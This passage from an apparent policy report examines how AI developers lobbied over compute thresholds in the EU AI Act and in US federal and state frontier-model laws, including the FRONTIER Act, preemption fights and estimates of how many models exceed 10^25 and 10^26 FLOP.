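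Microsoft preferred tests of what a model can do, but called compute the most practical proxy "for now," and better than counting training data or money. BSA was more hostile to compute thresholds. In May it had called the figures in the Commission's draft guidelines "an arbitrary threshold" and asked for a test based on a model's core capabilities. It also complained that constant revisions to the threshold would make it hard for companies to plan. This conflicts somewhat with Microsoft's request to raise the threshold, which would itself be a revision, though companies that it frees from duties are unlikely to object.

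Microsoft also wanted a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. It acknowledged that the law could not yet rely on benchmarks alone, because models quickly reach the maximum score and there are no standard methods. Making the test optional would spare developers some of that uncertainty, but it would mostly work in their favor, because they could choose whichever measure their model fell below. That would be the capability test for a large but mediocre model and the compute threshold for a small but very capable one. The performance clause in California's first draft of SB 1047 instead extended coverage to capable models that the compute threshold missed.

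### Changing the count instead of the number

Some of Microsoft's other requests concerned how to count compute, and a counting rule can have the same effect as a higher threshold.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The Commission's draft would have made them count the compute used to produce it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters would use about 4 × 10^24 operations to write 5 trillion tokens, or 40 percent of the EU threshold. If a developer then used 8 × 10^24 operations for training, counting the synthetic data would push the total over the threshold.

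Microsoft asked the Commission to drop the requirement to count compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers throw away much of the synthetic data they generate and can't isolate the compute that produced the rest. The first point is a fair objection to counting all of that compute, since discarded data doesn't improve the model. But if the Commission dropped the requirement, a developer that keeps nearly all of its synthetic data could use the exemption to stay below the threshold.

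Microsoft made a similar request about modified models. Under the draft, a modified model could enter the stricter tier if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 operations. For example, if a company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and a small firm adapts it with another 2 × 10^23, the total is 1.01 × 10^25. The small firm then becomes responsible for a systemic-risk model, although it did only about 2 percent of the computation. Microsoft thought this unfair and said the firm might not even know how much compute the original developer had used. It also warned that companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

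These are good arguments for sparing small firms, but they are weaker when one company does both the original and the later training. If developers could leave their own later training out of the total, they could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, release the model and improve it afterward. The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, and that word ought to prevent this sort of lawful avoidance.

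In the same paper that sought lighter rules, Microsoft also asked for a stricter reading of an exemption, which would have hurt a competitor. The Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, though not systemic-risk models. Microsoft wanted the Commission to make clear that restrictive licenses, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4, do not qualify.

### The guidelines of July 2025

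The Commission published its final guidelines on July 18, 2025, eight weeks after the consultation closed. According to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), they were partly an attempt to answer companies' complaints about the burden of the Act. The guidelines could not change the 10^25 threshold in Article 51, but they changed two other figures from the draft.

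The first threshold decides whether a model counts as general-purpose. The draft guidelines set it at 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images. *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German guide to the rules, gives the final figure as 10^23. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, so the draft would have covered such a model but the final guidelines do not.

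The second figure concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft, such a company would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modification took more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of 10^25. In the final version, the threshold is a third of the compute that went into the original model, and the fixed figure applies only if the company doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it.

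For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the change raises the limit from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^26. The larger the original model, the more a company gains from it. California's legislators had made the opposite change in SB 1047, replacing a percentage of the original compute with a fixed number.

The immediate effect was small, because the AI Office had assumed that no existing modification would reach even the lower limit for systemic-risk models. But developers are spending more on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the rule may become important.

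The Commission kept compute as its main measure, as Microsoft had recommended and against BSA's wishes. The higher figures helped many companies that had complained, although neither group had requested those specific figures in its published statement. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, so their numbers were much easier to change than those in the Act itself. The Commission raised the first figure tenfold within three months of proposing it.

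### The review of the threshold

The Commission had been considering changing the 10^25 threshold since at least early 2025, several months before Microsoft sent its paper. The immediate reason was DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model at a fraction of the usual cost. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. He said the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks.

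The number of models above 10^25 FLOP supports raising the threshold, but DeepSeek's success is a reason to lower it or rely more on capability tests. The Commission could also raise the threshold and use its power to designate individual models below it, but this would give the scientists and officials who pick those models much more work.

The review then moved slowly. In the summer of 2025 the Commission planned to brief EU governments that September on how it would update the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research arm, released six outside studies on classifying general-purpose models. Their subjects included the compute threshold and the use of safety benchmarks, MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*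 (2025) reported.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities but gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This combination is odd, because those criteria would help the Commission find dangerous models that a higher threshold no longer covered.

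By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. He described a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable for companies.

Lawmakers could have settled the matter themselves in the Digital Omnibus that July, but they didn't. The Omnibus's amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and the official text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since then either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from November 2026, covers that month's meetings of the EU's AI Board and the Act's advisory forum in some detail but mentions no change to the threshold.

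Microsoft has not won the 10^26 threshold it asked for, but there were reasons to raise the threshold beyond helping a company escape regulation. The independent scientists who wrote the code expected its strictest chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time. Prović, who works for the AI Office, compares this with about 33 models above the threshold in mid-2025. One company can have several models, so the mismatch was smaller than it looks. But it grows as more companies reach 10^25, and by 2026 some governments that had approved the Act thought the threshold was out of date.

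These people may not all want the same thing. A call for an "update" could mean a higher threshold, a capability test or both, and few experts would support Microsoft's version of the test, which only developers could choose to use. Still, the broad support for an update makes it harder to judge the effect of lobbying. If the Commission eventually chooses 10^26, it may have done so because its own researchers and the member states recommended it.

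Waiting has become riskier for developers above the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Late that month it sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. The Commission did not name them, and a request for information doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

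The timing is also politically bad for a change that would look like deregulation. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably not exempt either company's largest models, but officials would have to explain why they were exempting other developers.

Some advocates want the Commission to focus instead on checking how much compute developers have used. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the ones about compute.

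## Can federal law remove the state thresholds, and do developers want it to?

Congress can override the state thresholds by passing a law, but a president cannot do it by executive order. As of December 2026, Congress had not done so, despite several attempts since 2025. The earliest would have blocked state rules without replacing them. The more recent proposals from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would replace the state thresholds with a federal one, also set at 10^26 operations.

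The largest developers have generally asked for a single national rule. They disagree about how much it should require and whether states should have to stop regulating before Congress acts.

### The federal threshold that Trump revoked

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in the United States. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its plans, its protections against theft of the model and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was provisional and the Secretary of Commerce could replace it, so a developer that wanted a higher one had to persuade one department rather than a legislature.

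In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. It kept the threshold of 10^26, and the department expected it to cover no more than 15 companies. The department had not finished the regulation when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's order the same day.

There is little evidence that developers' lobbying caused the revocation. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had attacked the 2023 order as red tape that would hold back new companies. But Trump had already promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, nine months before the Commerce Department proposed its regulation. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The industry shared the first complaint, but the second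 had more to do with Trump's wider campaign.

The strongest argument for industry influence involves investors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. Their support may have strengthened his determination to keep his promise, but he had made it seven months earlier.

The largest developers also had little to gain from escaping the order (a small B in the earlier formula). In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks with governments, and the order made part of that promise a legal duty.

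The revocation may have made state regulation harder to oppose. In 2024 OpenAI told Senator Wiener that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. After the revocation in January 2025, no federal rule required developers to report on these models, and California enacted SB 53 eight months later.

### Attempts to block state laws

**The ten-year moratorium.** In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years. Special rules let the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern federal money. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding, so states would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws.

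The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, but the opposition was less united than that margin implies. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from their deal on a five-year version. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to losing their power to regulate.

The moratorium contained no federal threshold. No state threshold was in force yet, but New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June and California was considering SB 53. If the moratorium had survived, states could have lost the power to enforce both laws, and developers would have had no new federal duties.

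Some developers had asked for something similar. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Google also asked that month for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Both submissions came before the House wrote the moratorium, so they show that the companies wanted preemption but not that they wanted this version. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were pressing senators to pass the moratorium, though Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the idea of banning state rules that same month.

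Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long given how fast AI was changing. He wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their safety practices and thought states should be free to act until it did.

In late 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defense bill, which opponents are reluctant to block because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in early December, and the final bill left preemption out. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned that autumn for a national law. But Brockman gave his own money, so his support isn't evidence of OpenAI's official position.

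On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to get around Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous."

The order could not cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban states from regulating AI. The order left the decision to strike down a state law to judges, who would have to find that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law.

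A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state before a judge rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered software used for decisions such as hiring and lending and had no compute threshold. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one that relies on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but companies had been fighting the act since 2024 and the state had already postponed it.

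The order had less visible effect on the compute thresholds, though it may have encouraged New York to copy California's definitions. Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act, SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its own threshold in July 2026.

In a nonbinding framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. He also warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge," Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

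The Federal Trade Commission then tried another approach, asking in July for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. A policy statement is only an agency's opinion about the law, so states could ignore it unless a court agreed.

### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan took a different approach, offering federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. They released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

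The draft imposed duties on a developer of such a model only if its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $50 million. A developer with revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, also had to publish a safety framework and submit to reviews by a licensed "independent verification organization." Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these organizations would have judged whether the developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it followed them. The draft's standard for adequacy was that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

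In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Because "any" covered models of every size, a state could not have set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, even though the federal duties started at 10^26. Developers of models below 10^26 would have had neither state nor federal duties of this kind.

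The ban would also have covered much more than compute thresholds. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected it to displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labeling AI-generated content. States could still have regulated how people used AI after its release and kept their general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence.

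The independent reviews would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers could then have lobbied to renew the ban on state laws and let the reviews lapse, while their critics pressed for the opposite.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes resistance to the draft from groups representing industry, labor and civil society. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year ban and warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court," Broadband Breakfast reported.

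As a single bill, the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. The two put the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors by September, according to US House of Representatives records. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

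- Any developer that has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and register with the government.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also have a licensed organization assess at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

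The table applies California's law and the two federal proposals to hypothetical companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. The AI spending figures are three-year totals.

| Company | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue; $3 billion AI spending | Light duties | No duties | Light duties |
| Startup with $60 million in yearly revenue; $3 billion AI spending | Light duties | Light duties | Framework and compliance audit |
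| Retailer with $40 billion in yearly revenue; $500 million AI spending | Framework | Framework and adequacy review | Light duties |
| AI company with $1 billion in yearly revenue; $4 billion AI spending | Framework | Framework and adequacy review | Framework and compliance audit |
| AI company with $10 billion in yearly revenue; $30 billion AI spending | Framework | Framework and adequacy review | Framework, compliance audit and adequacy review |

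State law is harder on a retailer than on a well-funded AI startup. The FRONTIER Act's spending test reverses this if the startup has at least a little revenue. A laboratory that spent $20 billion before selling anything would still have only the lightest duties.

Between June and July, the bill dropped all of the retailer's heavier duties and stopped requiring the AI company with $1 billion in revenue to get an outside judgment on whether its precautions were good enough. It is unclear whether any company asked for either change. Other changes went against developers. The deadline for reporting most serious incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce gained the power to suspend a dangerous model.

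Even the bill's emergency power has an advantage for developers. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer would know which procedure the government had to follow and which court could review the decision.

The US House of Representatives text may burden small companies that modify large models. It counts the compute from "the original training run" together with any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. On a literal reading, the adapted model is above the threshold and the company is a frontier developer. Unlike SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines, the bill sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning. The company would be in the lowest tier but might still have to publish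 a report and disclose incidents involving a model it barely changed.

### One official to persuade

The June draft left the threshold to Congress, with a federal AI center making yearly recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold and the revenue and spending figures by regulation, but could not lower them.

The Under Secretary would have to choose figures that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The bill lists factors to consider, including inflation and how a change would affect some of the companies it regulates. Companies would have at least one formal chance to comment before each change, and a new figure could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

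This would change who developers lobby. In California they have to persuade the legislature to move the threshold, but here the Under Secretary alone could exempt a group of models across the whole country. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, for example, a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have federal duties. Only Congress could lower the threshold again, even if the Under Secretary later decided that raising it had been a mistake.

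### What would happen to the state thresholds?

The FRONTIER Act's limits on states are narrower than those in the June draft, but they have no expiration date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers.

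These three areas cover most of what the state threshold laws require, and Rep. Trahan's office named those laws as the bill's targets. States would lose control of the threshold, but their attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could sue over violations of the federal law.

The wording leaves at least two important questions open, one of which is what "new" means. California could argue that SB 53 is not new, since the state passed it before the federal bill existed. The sponsors plainly intended the bill to cover SB 53, and the bill forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it covers existing laws. But judges give more weight to the text of a law than to a summary from one representative's office, so California would have a reason to make that argument in court.

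It is also unclear whether a state could regulate models below the federal threshold. The preemption section refers to "an AI model" without limiting its size, which suggests that a state could not. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, meaning one above the threshold. A state that required safety reports for models above 10^25 operations could argue that the ban doesn't cover models below the federal threshold, because they pose no "catastrophic risk" as the bill defines it. If courts agreed, states could regulate the models that fell below the federal threshold when the Under Secretary raised it. Otherwise, each increase would create a group of models that neither level of government could regulate in this way.

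The section on state laws has no delayed start date, so it would apply from enactment, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that gap, a company could in theory take down the framework that SB 53 had required and publish nothing until the federal deadline. Most would probably leave theirs up, since they would soon need one again and removing it would look bad.

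### What developers want from Congress

A company that mainly wanted fewer duties would have preferred the 2025 moratorium to the FRONTIER Act. For the largest developers, the bill is stricter than any state law it would replace, because it requires outside experts to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

OpenAI has become more willing to accept this kind of regulation. In March 2025 it wanted relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules and supported outside audits, but did not endorse the FRONTIER Act. Withholding its endorsement was probably a good bargaining position while the text was still changing. Anthropic took a similar position in 2024, when it offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators accepted all its amendments.

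Anthropic has also said that it prefers federal regulation, but it has been willing to accept state thresholds until Congress passes a national rule, and it supported SB 53 and SB 315. Google put more emphasis on stopping the states in its 2025 submission. It objected to a patchwork of state rules on frontier models and suggested that the federal government should regulate these models instead.

Meta's and Microsoft's views are harder to separate from those of their lobbyists. Both reportedly wanted the moratorium, but a company can support a ban on state laws without wanting the federal audits that Obernolte and Trahan later attached to one. Microsoft asked the EU for a threshold of 10^26, which suggests that it would at least accept that figure.

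A deal seems possible. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, Saxena reports. The trade groups have been less supportive. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. It had also opposed the audits in Illinois, which OpenAI and Anthropic accepted, so it does not always speak for the frontier developers.

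### One rule or fifty?

Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow a different AI law in every state. Rep. Obernolte's office promised the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" in a published statement. At a conference in December 2026, Schruers said the goal was a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake. He worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs.

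These are reasonable concerns about AI law in general but weaker objections to the compute thresholds. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test, and very few small businesses train models that large. Preempting SB 53 also would not solve one of Schruers's main examples, which comes from online safety, where some laws require websites to check users' ages and others limit the data they can collect to do so.

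CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers all state AI laws, of which 131 passed in 2025 alone, so it is of almost no use for judging the value of replacing three similar laws on frontier models.

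Preemption would help developers much more by protecting them from future state laws than by relieving them of the ones they already follow. Illinois has already added an audit requirement that the other two states lack, and another state could choose a threshold of 10^25 or drop the revenue test. A developer would then have to meet the strictest requirement anywhere it did business.

Opponents of preemption see the same possibility as a reason to leave states alone. Utah's Doug Fiefia, a Republican who sponsored a bill with a threshold of 10^26, called states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide Congress. He also criticized the time limit in the June draft, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reports. The July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

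But Fiefia would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the compute thresholds address. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people in every state, whichever one regulates its developer. Fiefia generally opposes preemption, but he is closer to the industry on this point, although he presumably wants Congress to pass something at least as strong as his own bill first.

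Butler also accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but he thinks Congress should match the strongest protections in state law. Companies would then have little reason to complain about differences between states, because the federal rule would usually be as strict as any state's. Courts could settle direct conflicts without a broad ban on state laws. This approach would not satisfy a developer that hoped preemption would also lighten its duties.

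### After the November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Later that month Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

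A floor would take away much of what developers hoped to gain from the bill. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, or New York restored its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, companies would have to obey both state and federal rules.

It can also be hard to decide which law is stricter. In the example above, SB 53 requires more of the retailer than the original FRONTIER Act does, but less of the startup with $60 million in revenue. If the revised bill keeps the same tiers, a court comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide which is stricter overall. If it instead compared them company by company, it might leave SB 53 in force for the retailer and displace it for the startup. Developers could then face more complicated rules than they do now.

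The election also made preemption more valuable to developers and harder to get. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass frontier AI laws. Yet a Democratic House is less likely to preempt those laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Trahan would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported her. Trump could also veto a bill that left stricter state laws in place, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

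Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December on a bill combining the pieces of the original draft. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. New York's threshold takes effect two days earlier.

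## Which developers gain when a threshold moves?

In mid-2025, Microsoft asked the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. At the time, the change would have removed most of the known models from the stricter tier, including several from OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the end of 2026, it would probably have helped the largest developers less, because their new models used more training compute, and helped smaller developers more.

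### How many models are above each threshold?

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The list includes 33 models above the EU's threshold, the newest from mid-2025.

Epoch gives figures for 25 of the 33 models. Only two are above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch calls the Claude figure speculative and thinks the true amount could be as low as 5 × 10^25. The other eight models all come from OpenAI and Google. Epoch included them because they perform well and both companies have enough chips to train at that scale.

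If a developer discloses a model's parameters and training tokens, or its chips and training time, Epoch can calculate the compute directly. Otherwise it often estimates compute from test scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch also found 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

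In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But it also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Some developer may have trained a model with that much compute without disclosing it.

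Developers may also have found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments to make training more efficient. It notes that experts did not consider Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

There are only forecasts for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, chip prices and the number of new models. It counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, and leaves out obscure models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts how many models will exceed the EU's threshold.

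| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Number of models | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, possibly up to 55 | Epoch's count |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2, one of them speculative | Epoch's count |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch's forecast of May 2025 |
| 10^26 | Start of 2030 | About 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch's forecast of May 2025 |

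### What a tenfold increase would do

Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the EU would no longer presume that the model had systemic risk. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, would stay in the stricter tier unless the Commission raised the threshold fiftyfold.

The change Microsoft requested therefore wouldn't exempt a model as large as Grok 4, although it might exempt the same developer's smaller models. But few developers had a model that large in mid-2025. Every OpenAI, Google and Meta model for which Epoch gives a figure was below 10^26, including GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If the Commission had agreed to Microsoft's request that August, several leading companies would have gained a good deal.

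Developers just below a higher threshold would not benefit from it for long. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer whose largest model used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in a little over three months. When Anthropic accepted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, its largest model had used about 3.6 × 10^25. Ten months later it released Claude Opus 4, which probably used more than 10^26.

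A higher threshold also favors developers with better training methods, because they need fewer operations to reach a given capability. If two companies build equally dangerous models, one with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other with 2 × 10^26, a threshold of 10^26 covers only the less efficient company.

How much a company gains also depends on how many models it has. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 on Epoch's list. Suppose that being in the EU's stricter tier costs a company $5 million a year for its safety framework and staff, plus $1 million for each model. A leader with eight models pays $13 million. If a higher threshold takes six of them out of the tier, the leader still needs the framework and pays $7 million. A follower with two models also pays $7 million at first, but pays nothing if both leave the tier. The follower therefore saves $7 million, compared with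 the leader's $6 million, and its budget is much smaller.

### Five developers and three tests

Several American rules consider both a developer's compute and its revenue or spending. The table shows how they would treat five developers. The compute figures are Epoch's estimates for models from 2025 or earlier, and some of these companies have probably trained larger models since. The revenue and spending answers are rough estimates based on each company's size, and they assume it has trained a model above 10^26.

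| Developer | Largest model with an estimate (FLOP) | Is that model above 10^26? | Is revenue above $500 million? | Would it be in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes | Yes, with its parent SpaceX | Probably |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
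| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | No | Probably not | No |
| Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | No | Yes | Probably not |

Mistral would benefit from both a higher compute threshold and a revenue test. Meta would benefit from a higher threshold only until it trained a bigger model, and its revenue is far too large for any of the exemptions. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a revenue test wouldn't help it. But to fall in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, a developer must also spend at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months, which would probably exclude Aramco, since it has one large language model.

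A slightly higher compute threshold or a revenue test would not help xAI or Anthropic, which have more to gain from lighter duties or a single national rule. This fits how Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied in the United States, where they argued about enforcement, audits and who should regulate but did not try to change the 10^26 compute threshold.

Microsoft's request for 10^26 also makes sense. Epoch checked Microsoft's releases and put none on the list of 33, so in mid-2025 the company was probably a follower in training its own models, although it sold OpenAI's. With a threshold of 10^26, Microsoft could have trained several mid-sized models, or adapted other companies' models, before it faced the heavier duties.

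Money thresholds can divide developers in the same way. Under the US House of Representatives text, revenue and spending are recalculated at the start of every month. A company with enough revenue that had spent $12 billion on AI over the previous 36 months would be in the highest tier. If the Under Secretary raised the spending threshold to $15 billion, the company would no longer need regular assessments by a licensed organization, though it would still need the yearly audit. A rival that had spent $40 billion would still need both, so it would have a reason to oppose the change.

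### Do leaders want rules that burden their rivals?

A company might also support a rule because it hurts competitors more. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. This is the classic form of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use the term more broadly, for any case where industry influence leads to a policy against the public interest. By their definition, capture can result in a rule that is too weak, but a good rule doesn't count as capture just because a company requested it.

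AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than the companies do. Officials who recognize this gap in knowledge ask for expert advice, and the dominant companies that supply it have an interest in the outcome.

To find out how companies were using their influence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five were with researchers, six were with representatives of American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four were with people at European and British think tanks. The team asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence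 policy and asked which ones mattered. Two members of the team independently sorted the answers into categories.

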